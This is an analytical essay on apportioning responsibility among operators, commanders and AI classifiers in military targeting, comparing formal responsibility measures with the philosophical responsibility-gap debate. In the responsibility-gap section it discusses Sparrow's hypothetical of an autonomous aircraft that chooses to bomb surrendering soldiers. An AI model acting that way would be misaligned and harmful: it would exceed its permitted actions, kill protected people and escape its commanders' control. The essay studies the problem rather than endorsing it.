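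An operator's share can fall as the operator's judgement improves. If an operator decides independently of the machine, without looking at its label, and each is right 90% of the time, they agree in 82 cases out of 100 and the operator's share is 68%. If each is right 99% of the time, they agree in 98 cases and the share is 14%, although the operator still doesn't look at the label.

Douer and Meyer set out to prove that the human's share approaches 100% as the operator becomes far more sensitive than the machine. They reason that such an operator will ignore the machine's label, so the decision and the label become unrelated. But the two remain related because both depend on what the object is. The result holds if the machine becomes worthless, but not if a perfect operator works beside a good machine.

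The choice of data can change the share even more. Suppose software scans 10,000 people and puts 100 of them on a target list, and an officer approves 99 of the 100. If an analyst uses only the list, everyone on it has the same label, "target", so the label doesn't help predict whom the officer will approve, and the officer's share is 100%. If the analyst also includes the 9,900 people whom the software left off the list and nobody attacked, the share is 1%. An army that wanted to show that its officers were in charge could publish the 100% figure, and the calculation would be correct.

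### What the assumptions rescue

Douer and Meyer assume no internal noise, meaning that nothing random happens to information inside the combined system. Any uncertainty that remains once the label is known must then come from the operator's own information and preferences. If this rules out deciding by coin flip, it removes the coin-flipper from the theoretical model, in which a rational operator would never decide that way. It doesn't help with measured shares, because researchers can't assume that 60 students or a tired crew will have no lapses.

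They also assume that the mix of objects, the operator's skills and the software stay the same. An operator's share changes with learning or fatigue, so Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation to see whether the share settles. That is good advice for a factory, but in a war the enemy may change its vehicles before anyone has collected enough cases. The coin-flipper and the expert are also just as puzzling when conditions are stable.

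The third restriction, that the share is an average over many decisions, does more to explain the expert's zero. It means that, over the recorded cases, an army that had replaced the expert with a rule to obey the machine would have attacked exactly the same objects. This is useful to someone who designs the system or decides how many experts to train. It does not show that the expert decided nothing, or that the machine would do as well next month. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops separate measures for single events.

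Averaging can also hide rare but important interventions. At even odds, an operator who overrules the label once in 10,000 cases has a share of about 0.15%. If that one case was a crowded hospital, the operator may have been the most valuable part of the system.

Trainers could distinguish some of these operators by secretly reversing some labels in a simulator. The expert would make the same decisions as before, while an operator who merely obeys would follow the reversed labels. Trainers could also ask operators to record a judgement before seeing the label, as the first person does in the tie-breaking arrangement, to learn how much of the agreement existed before the machine could have influenced anyone.

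### Rival measures and later work

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, comment that ResQu rests on the variability that the human introduces, and that it divides responsibility between two parties, the human and the automation. Their own measure treats people and machines alike. It compares the safe moves that one agent has left after another agent's action with those it would have had if the other had done what was normally expected:

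$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{\text{safe moves expected} - \text{safe moves left}}{\text{safe moves expected}}$$

Suppose a helicopter would have 20 safe manoeuvres if a nearby drone kept to its course, but has 5 after the drone turns towards it. The drone's responsibility for the helicopter's path is then 0.75, because the turn removed 15 of the 20 manoeuvres. The value is the same whether a pilot, a program or a coin toss determined the turn. This measure counts a predictable action as much as a surprising one, so it avoids the problem with the expert.

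The measure proposed by George and colleagues requires somebody to decide what the drone was expected to do, and they show that the same move can count as considerate or aggressive depending on that expectation. Their measure also concerns agents that move through a shared space. It could help investigate a collision between a drone and a helicopter, but not an officer's approval of names on a list, because the officer restricts nobody's path in this sense.

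The measure also fails when two agents each do enough to cause the result. If two vehicles close in on a third from opposite sides, each scores zero, because the other alone would have left the third with no safe move. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, therefore score the group, and the pair gets the full 1. They also rank the members in tiers. Agents that restrict somebody without help from others go in the top tier, and agents whose influence appears only when added to theirs go lower. The expert and the machine that always agree are in a similar position to the two vehicles. Neither adds anything to the other, but together they account for every decision, and a joint score would at least prevent an investigator from concluding from two zeros that neither caused the decision.

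*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how each part of a system responds to the others. The equations would distinguish the infallible operator from the obedient one, because only the obedient operator would respond to a changed label. But the analyst has to know the equations, and a log of labels and decisions does not contain them.

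*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on crediting AI in mathematical research, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless the quantity being divided is specified. For example, a person may reduce a problem to a simpler one, which lets an AI prove a lemma, which lets the person finish the proof. The paper recommends describing what each did instead. ResQu does specify its quantity, so the objection applies less to its formula than to quoting "47%" without the table of labels and decisions behind it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) adds that AI can shape small decisions without its users noticing, and that a record of contributions is evidence about accountability but does not settle it. A low share therefore does not by itself show that an operator is less to blame.

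Decisions made in stages are a further problem for a formula that covers one label and one response. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2024) extends the approach to events in which conditions change as the decisions unfold, and *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* reports an experiment with linked decisions of this kind. An officer might first choose which of two villages a drone should search, and then approve every vehicle that its software marks there. If an analyst applies ResQu to the approvals alone, the officer's share is zero, although the first choice determined which village's vehicles were at risk.

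## Judging one past strike

An operator's average share does not show who caused one particular death. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the operator had a share of just under 20% and attacked 185 objects, 178 on the machine's recommendation and seven against its label. If one of the 185 turns out to have been a family car, the operator's share is the same whether the operator followed the machine's recommendation or overruled it. Douer and Meyer accept that nobody can calculate this share for a single event, because entropy requires a distribution and one event supplies only one value of each variable.

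Courts face the same difficulty with medicines. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who said that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and also that it had done so in the individual cases. Everyone may agree that a woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but still disagree about whether the drug caused it.

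Statistics can only give a range for the probability that a classifier caused the civilian deaths in a particular strike. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives an example in which 30% of people with a headache recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Of every 30 people who recover with aspirin, between 0 and 12 would have recovered without it, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%. A bigger trial would not narrow that range. The same range would apply if using a classifier raised the proportion of strikes that kill civilians from 12% to 30% and an investigator wanted to know whether it had caused the deaths in one of them. The paper also shows that evidence about the steps between cause and effect can narrow the range, and an investigation of a strike can look for such evidence.

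### Counting the other changes needed

The usual test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act. Suppose three reviewers vote on a strike, a majority decides, and all three approve. If one of them had voted no, the strike would still have gone ahead by 2–1, so by this test none of them caused it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by allowing other facts to change first. Let $N$ be the smallest number of other changes after which the person's act would have decided the outcome. Then

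$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

A refusal by any of the three reviewers would stop the strike only if one colleague had already switched to a refusal, making the vote 2–1. So $N = 1$, and each reviewer scores 1/2. Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

These scores don't add up to a fixed total. The three reviewers' scores sum to 1.5, but after a 2–1 vote the two who approved would score 1 each. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proposes a measure that divides up the part of the risk that the agents could have avoided together. In its example, two vehicles approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, leaving a 12% risk of a crash. By not braking, the first vehicle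 raises the risk from 12% to 60% if the other brakes, and from 20% to 100% if it doesn't. The first vehicle's share is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The second vehicle's share is 0.24, and the two shares add up to the avoidable risk of 0.88.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which people are responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The table applies all three approaches to reviewers who vote at the same time.

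| Vote and rule | Chockler and Halpern's score for each approver | Mu and Najib's share for each approver | Could one reviewer have guaranteed prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0, majority decides | 1/2 | 1/3 | No |
| 2–1, majority decides | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| 3–0, all must approve | 1 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 3–0, one approval is enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | No |

An army could therefore lower its officers' scores by adding reviewers. If eleven people unanimously approve a strike that needs only a majority, each scores only 1/6, although each did the same thing as each of the three. Requiring everyone's approval removes this effect from Chockler and Halpern's score, because any one refusal would then stop the strike.

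The score also depends on how finely the investigator describes the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. A model that records only who threw gives each of them 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit gives Suzy 1 and Billy 0. But if the investigator rules out Billy throwing and missing, because his aim is perfect, Suzy's score falls back to 1/2. Two drone crews who fire at the same van could similarly dispute their scores, and the answer would depend on which missile arrived first.

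Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of both measures.

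*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. This match may not hold for teams that include machines. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, an AI tells a person to hack bank accounts and the person obeys. Participants rated the person as much more of a cause than the AI (83 versus 57), although their answers about what would have happened otherwise did not differ between the two.

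### The operator's judgement and the operator's act

Douer and Meyer's retrospective measures (2023) apply to one person and one system. They assess how much the person contributed to the judgement separately from how reasonable the resulting act was.

In their example, an operator should accept signals and reject noise. For a weapon, a signal is a target and accepting it means attacking. The system is as accurate as the machine in the earlier example of 1,000 objects, and 20% of objects are again signals, so an object it labels "signal" has about a 72% probability of being one. But the operator's own observation is roughly 30 times as likely if the object is noise as if it is a signal. Without the system, that observation would put the probability of a signal at 1%. Dividing the system's odds of 72 to 28 by 30 combines the two and gives a probability of 8%.

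Write $s$ for the system's estimate (72%), $h$ for the human's (1%) and $c$ for the combined one (8%). The human's share is

$$\frac{D(c,s)}{D(c,s)+D(c,h)} = \frac{0.58}{0.58+0.16} \approx 79\%$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets that have nothing in common. (The unrounded distances give 79%.) The combined estimate lies much closer to the human's than to the system's, so the human supplied most of the judgement despite being the less accurate observer on average.

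The operator rejects the object, and it turns out to have been a signal. To judge that act, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to each correct decision, −10 to accepting noise and −20 to missing a signal. At the moment of decision, the expected values were

$$\text{accept: } 0.08\times10 + 0.92\times(-10) = -8.4$$
$$\text{reject: } 0.08\times(-20) + 0.92\times10 = 7.6$$

The reasonableness of an act is $e$ raised to its expected value, divided by $e$ raised to the highest expected value available. Rejecting had the highest expected value, so its score is 1, which means fully reasonable, even though it led to a loss.

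Now suppose the operator had the same evidence but attacked, and the object was harmless. The share is still 79%, because it depends only on the evidence. The reasonableness of the attack is $e^{-8.4}/e^{7.6} = e^{-16}$, or about one in ten million. An investigator who reported only the share could not distinguish a careful refusal from a reckless attack.

A wrongful attack can also count as fully reasonable. Suppose the system classifies a signal as noise, but the operator sees something about 30 times as likely to be a target as noise. The combined probability of a target is then 71%, and the human's share is 76%. Attacking has an expected value of about 4 and holding fire about −11, so the attack gets the full reasonableness score of 1, although 29% of such attacks hit something harmless. If the penalty for a wrongful attack were more than about 62 points instead of 10, holding fire would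 be the better choice.

The reasonableness measure also depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten leaves the operator's best choice unchanged, but it raises the reasonableness of the reckless attack from almost zero to $e^{-1.6}$, or 0.20. The measure can show which act was better, but its size means little unless somebody has justified the scale. The share's weakness is that it assumes the operator combined the evidence perfectly, so someone who saw the contrary evidence and ignored it would still get 79%.

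### Replaying the event with another decision

An investigator can enter what happened into the equations of a structural causal model, change one decision and work out what would have followed. Qi and colleagues use such a model for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They call an error avoidable if it would not have happened with the person deciding alone, and inevitable if it would have happened anyway.

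Qi and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, and they assign responsibility for these to the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism. The AI had referred two of the inevitable errors to the "doctor", which they hold responsible for those two. The AI had decided the other 83 cases itself. Referring them would have changed nothing, but Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers responsible, adding to the causal finding a judgement that a responsible AI has a duty to ask for help when it might be wrong.

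Using a program as the doctor also made the replay easy, because a program can look at the same X-ray again as if for the first time. An officer cannot review a strike this way after learning that the building was a school.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, adds that an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's act caused it and the agent believed that another available act would have made it less likely. Beckers also covers agents who think their act makes no difference, such as a member of a firing squad who is certain that the prisoner will die even if they hold fire. That person is still responsible if holding fire would have lowered their chance of being a cause of the death without making the death more likely. Otherwise every member of the squad could escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

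The probabilities in this definition are the agent's own, so an officer who avoids asking questions can get a low score. Chockler and Halpern discuss a remedy for their measure of blame, using the example of a doctor who gives a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. A court might calculate blame from what the doctor *should* have known, but somebody must then decide which checks the doctor ought to have made.

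### One strike, three people's work

Suppose a classifier labels a van as a rocket launcher. An analyst sees the label, studies the video and reports "launcher" to a commander who approves a strike if either the classifier or the analyst identifies a launcher. The commander approves this one, and it kills a family.

The classifier is as accurate as the system in Douer and Meyer's example, so its "launcher" label means a 72% chance of a launcher. The analyst thought an ordinary van was twice as likely as a launcher to produce what the video showed. Without the label, the analyst would have put the chance of a launcher at 11% and reported "van". The label raised the chance to 56%, which made "launcher" the better report under Douer and Meyer's payoffs. The commander saw only the classifier's label and the analyst's report. The commander believed that the analyst had judged independently and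 was right nine times in ten, and so put the chance at 96%.

| Measure | Classifier | Analyst | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's score | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Human's share in the judgement | Not applicable | 25% | 0% |
| Reasonableness of the act | Not applicable | 1 | 1 |

The commander scores 1 because a refusal would have stopped the strike. The classifier also scores 1, because a "harmless" label would have changed the analyst's report too. The analyst scores 1/2, because the commander would have approved on the label alone. If the commander had required the classifier and the analyst to agree, the analyst would also score 1.

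Under Douer and Meyer's measure, the commander's share is zero because the commander had no separate observation. The measure covers only one human and one machine, so the investigator has to treat the analyst's report as part of "the system" to get this figure.

Under Qi and colleagues' definition, the deaths were avoidable because the analyst would have reported a van without the classifier. Their rule would assign responsibility to the classifier and its designers. But that rule suits errors that no person saw, and here two people reviewed the case. The classifier's label had influenced one of them, and the other had mistaken that person's report for independent confirmation.

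The commander believed there was a 4% chance that the van was harmless, and refusing the strike would have removed the risk. Beckers's degree of responsibility starts from this difference of 0.04. If the commander had asked how sure the analyst was, the difference would have been 0.44. The analyst knew that the commander would approve the strike anyway, so the report did not change the risk. The analyst is still responsible, like the member of the firing squad, but the degree depends on how much weight the investigator gives to being a cause.

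The classifier had a large effect under all three approaches. Their results differ most for the commander, who had complete power to stop the strike, contributed no evidence and knew of only a small risk. An inquiry that reported just one of these facts would mislead its readers.

### Records that would allow the comparison

None of these calculations is possible from a log that shows only "launcher" and "approved".

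| Tool | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's score | Who could approve or refuse, and how many approvals the strike needed; every vote, including refusals; the order and time of each command and impact |
| Douer and Meyer's measures | The exact display; the classifier's error rates and the proportion of real targets at the time; what the operator saw independently, preferably noted before the label appeared; the values placed on each kind of mistake |
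| Structural causal models | The software version, settings and input data, so that investigators can rerun it; the age and source of the intelligence; when each person saw each item; the options offered, including any way to delay; what each person knew or could have asked |

Timings matter because an operator may have had a "refuse" button but too little time to decide whether to use it. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on AI-derived recommendations that they must answer for but cannot fully audit. The age of the data matters because a correct reading of old data can still lead to a wrongful strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the strike on the school in Minab to outdated or incomplete intelligence combined with systems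 built to turn it into decisions faster.

As of July 2026, outsiders could not test that explanation because the Pentagon had still not published the results of its investigation. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded that month that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

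Records also need protection from people who have a reason to alter them. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that every person and machine in a system sign each message and list the earlier messages it responds to, so that deleting one leaves a visible gap. Software then calculates degrees of responsibility from the verified messages, and treats a required order that nobody gave, such as a halt, as a possible cause. In simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, this method never blamed anyone, while language models asked to judge the same accidents always blamed someone.

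Du and Chen tested the method on simulated robots and on AI agents solving mathematics problems, so its performance in a war is unknown. It requires all influence to pass through the recorded channel, which a shouted warning or a private phone call would bypass. Signatures also can't stop a dishonest insider from arranging events so that an innocent colleague's message triggers the harm, so Du and Chen find someone culpable only if that person's own recorded conduct broke a duty. When they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

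## From causal contribution to moral and legal responsibility

Causal facts alone did not settle who was culpable in Du and Chen's simulations. Blame also depends on what people could control and what they knew. Some philosophers argue that certain weapons will kill people in cases where nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's manufacturer and its user. The user can learn from the manual what the device will do, so a user who follows it takes over control and therefore responsibility. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after delivery fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to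 the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible, even though the aircraft has not malfunctioned. The programmers could not foresee what the machine would learn, and they may have warned the buyers that this could happen. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because in Sparrow's view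 punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

Together, the two papers supply this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a killing only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. With some autonomous weapons, no person has enough of either.
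3. So nobody is responsible for some of the killings.
4. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody is responsible for such killings.
5. So it is wrong to use these weapons.

Matthias argued only for the first three steps. He thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to find new moral and legal rules for them. Sparrow added the last two steps. If nobody answers for a death, the killers have treated their enemy "like vermin", the victim's relatives never learn who was responsible or why, and prosecutors have nobody to charge. An army could punish the commanding officer, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

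### Control at an earlier time

A drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible, having chosen to drink while knowing that a drive home would follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this case to show that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A commander who cannot recall a weapon an hour after launch may likewise be responsible because of what they knew and decided at launch. Responsibility still requires control and foresight at some point, but not necessarily at the moment of harm.

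In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who had accepted this responsibility would have a strong reason to insist on careful testing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it, just as offering to serve a friend's prison sentence does not make someone guilty of the friend's crime. The proposal therefore suits resignations and compensation better than punishment.

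### Choosing to use an unpredictable weapon

The premise that nobody has enough control is easier to dispute. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that leaders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the unjust harm that results if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable it was. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. Unpredictability reduces control but does not necessarily remove it. How much remains depends on factors such as whether the weapon can learn during a mission, how far it can travel, how much explosive it carries and whether civilians are nearby.

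Average error rates matter when assigning responsibility for weapons, even though they do not show which attacks will go wrong. Matthias did not consider such figures a useful answer to the question of responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, that does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But suppose tests show that 2% of a drone's attacks hit the wrong target, and a commander authorises 200 attacks. The commander should expect about four to hit the wrong target and can be 98% sure that at least one will. An officer who shells a position beside a village has the same kind of knowledge, and is not excused by not knowing which shell would go astray.

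Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for existing weapons, but thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which such a machine "could" act otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". Even if the machine does choose, that does not by itself free the commander of responsibility. A moneylender who sends a violent man to collect a debt is responsible for taking that risk, even though the man makes his own choices and is also to blame.

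Miller's objection works only if somebody knew about the risk or could have found out. A weapon that learns in the field may attack the wrong target 2% of the time in tests and 20% of the time a month later. Its commander is at fault for using a weapon that could change without warning, but that is a lesser wrong than ordering the killing of prisoners. If the weapon then bombs surrendering soldiers, the result is a massacre, though the worst anyone did was to be careless. Miller's objection does not remove this narrower gap between the gravity of the harm and anyone's fault. The gap is also less remote than it was in 2007, since language models with access to tools can pursue complex goals independently over long periods, as *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

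### Responsibility that several people share

People can be responsible for an attack even if no single person controlled it. In one of Miller's examples, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is planting a bomb. A drone crew studies video of him, the commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each contributes to an end that they all share, and each has that end only because the others do. On Miller's account, each is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. This joint responsibility is not a fixed total divided among them, so each person's responsibility need not shrink as more people join, whereas Chockler and Halpern's score can. Miller argues that the drone's software bears no responsibility because machines have functions but no intentions or moral understanding.

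The account works best when the team achieves what it set out to do. If the man turns out to be a farmer digging a ditch, nobody in the team aimed to kill a farmer. Their joint responsibility must then come from an omission, such as not looking for an explosive before firing. If each of the four took every reasonable precaution, their combined conduct does not amount to a fault. The programmer who wrote the recognition software years earlier may never have shared the team's aim.

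Miller also suggests closing gaps in advance by redesigning people's roles. For example, an army could give one officer the duty to prevent a weapon's software from updating itself during missions. If the software updates and the weapon attacks a bus, the army can ask whether that officer neglected the duty. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* similarly uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible. But as with Wood's handlers, assigning someone a duty is fair only if they can perform it.

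### Whether a gap makes a weapon wrong to use

Matthias observed that people accept some losses for which nobody is to blame. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals from Earth take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss and does not blame the technician. Sparrow agrees that accidents without a culprit happen in war, and condemns only weapons for which this is typical. An occasional gap in responsibility would therefore not be enough to support a ban.

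The premise is hardest to accept when the weapon someone can be held responsible for kills more people. Suppose a piloted aircraft would kill six civilians in an attack on a depot, and its pilot would be held responsible for their deaths. An autonomous weapon would kill one, and nobody would be held responsible. If this were typical of the weapon, Sparrow's principle would forbid using it, and five more people would die. Sparrow could reply that armies grow careless when nobody can be prosecuted, so the autonomous weapon would kill more people in the long run. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how armies behave, which evidence could refute.

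The appeal to respect does not depend on such predictions. Sparrow developed it in a later article, and *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons do not really differ in this respect from weapons that people already accept. This objection is weaker against Sparrow than against someone who approves of every conventional weapon, because in 2007 Sparrow had already condemned anti-personnel mines on the ground that nobody who lays them decides who will die.

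### Tracking and tracing

If responsibility can trace back to earlier choices, an investigator needs to know which choices to look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer an answer in their account of meaningful human control. They adapt it from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and machines acting together.

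Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts relevant to those reasons. For example, the system would detect any children at the target and hold back, but would not report children who were not there. If the people in charge had different moral reasons, its behaviour would change accordingly.

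A good test record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf pictures contained it. Suppose a test has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with all the wolves in snow and all the huskies on grass. The classifier's label then provides 1 bit of information about the animal. If half of each kind are in snow, it provides none. The classifier is the same in both tests, but the first could not have revealed the problem. To check for tracking, testers have to vary both relevant and irrelevant features and see which ones change the result.

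Miller doubts that any weapon could pass such a test on its own. Software can follow a substitute for a moral rule, such as firing only at armed figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to anyone else. But a wounded soldier lying beside a rifle fits that description and is not a lawful target. Miller predicts that no set of physical features will reliably match moral ones. Tracking does not require a machine to understand morality, however, because the people in the system can supply some of the responses. Commanders can also keep a weapon away from places where its substitute rule would fail.

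The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it confuses buses with lorries but assume that commanders will decide where it is safe to use. The commanders accept that they are responsible but have had too little training to know about this flaw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap here, even though nobody meant to misuse the drone, because no one person has both the knowledge and the acceptance of responsibility.

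Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a later crash, even if by then the system left no way to prevent it. Pilots cannot inspect everything, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If designers fail to do this, responsibility may trace back to them.

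### How this differs from an engineer's idea of control

A missile that locks on to a ferry and follows its every turn is well controlled in the engineering sense, but its behavior does not track any reason that the missile's crew would accept. Miller uses "machine control" to mean a machine's ability to select among options and correct itself by feedback. In Miller's account, human control also requires understanding what is at stake and being able to act otherwise for moral reasons.

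People can also have meaningful control without feedback. Wiener's gunners could not influence a shell during its 20 seconds in the air, but they knew what it would do and could choose not to fire over a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person who is far away, or who acted much earlier, may still be in control. But they doubt that existing military procedures and training would give commanders enough understanding of autonomous weapons.

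In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff recounts that Richard Moyes, of the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and that the two began working on it together in 2014. They meant the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force before, during and after a war. Roff thinks much of the debate has confused this with steering the weapon. Nobody has physical control of a stone once it leaves a sling, so Roff sees no sense in demanding such control of an autonomous weapon. Moyes's original list included a "positive action" by an operator in each attack, but that action could be the launch itself, which is consistent with Roff's point.

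Rules and processes can still fail to give anyone control. The programmers and commanders in the drone example might have filled in every form their procedures required and still lacked control. Tracking and tracing are more demanding because they depend on what the weapon would do and what particular people understand.

To apply these conditions, an analyst must still decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about both. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and there is no responsibility gap because the commander is plainly guilty.

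### Small shares and blame

Douer and Meyer warn that the law may place full responsibility on a person who had almost no effect on the outcome. Their warning gives some support to the inference that an operator who contributed little to a decision deserves little blame for it. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes an untrained, uninformed person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on, and calls this person a "human rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat.

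M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a position in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver when a difficult situation arises on a motorway. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to deal with it, so blaming the driver hides a fault in the design. The paper concludes that human-machine teams should leave moral decisions to people, but only when those people have enough time and information to make them.

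But a small share of causal responsibility can also result from neglect. A night watchman who sleeps through every shift is perfectly predictable, but that does not excuse him if there is a burglary. ResQu cannot show why an operator was so predictable.

Suppose two officers each approve all 500 strikes that their software recommends in a month, and 25 of each officer's strikes are wrongful. The first officer sees only the software's label. The second has ten minutes for each case and can open a recent photograph with one click, but never does. The photographs would have exposed 20 of the 25 mistakes. If the data include the vehicles that the software passed over and nobody attacked, both officers have a share of 0%, even though the second could have prevented 20 wrongful strikes by doing the job properly while the first had no way to identify any.

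Both officers' approvals helped cause strikes, even though both officers score zero. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a threshold, which a person passes by being *a* cause of an event, however many other causes there were. They suggest testing for this by asking whether the person's action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the event about. In this example, a recommendation is enough for a strike only when combined with an approval. Both officers therefore pass the test for every strike, and the difference in blame has to come from what each of them could and should have done.

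Causation still affects what the second officer is to blame for. The officer was equally careless in all 25 cases, but in five of them the photographs would not have revealed the mistake, so looking would have saved nobody. It is natural to blame the officer for carelessness in all 25 cases but for the deaths in only 20. This judgement depends on comparing what the officer did with what a careful officer would have done, whereas ResQu compares it with what the label predicted.

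To assess an officer who caught none of 25 mistakes, an investigator could give the same cases to several other trained officers, with the same equipment and time, without telling them which strikes went wrong. If most of them catch 20, the first officer bears some responsibility. If they also catch none, the fault probably lies with whoever designed the job or set its pace.

A high share does not always mean the operator is to blame, either. The operator in Douer and Meyer's example had a 79% share in a reasonable refusal that turned out badly. Douer and Meyer's warning therefore holds for operators who lacked the time, information or freedom to do anything else. A low share is a reason to look for those conditions, but it does not prove they existed.

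### Criminal, command and state responsibility

Legal rules differ in how much control and knowledge they require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The table shows how the main forms of responsibility apply when a drone mistakes a bus for a military lorry.

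| Legal form | Who answers | What a claimant or prosecutor must usually show | Difficulty in the case of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | An individual | The person intended to attack civilians, or knew that they were doing so | Everyone thought it was a lorry |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | Software cannot commit a crime |
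| State responsibility | The state | Its armed forces broke an international rule | A reasonable mistake may not break any rule |
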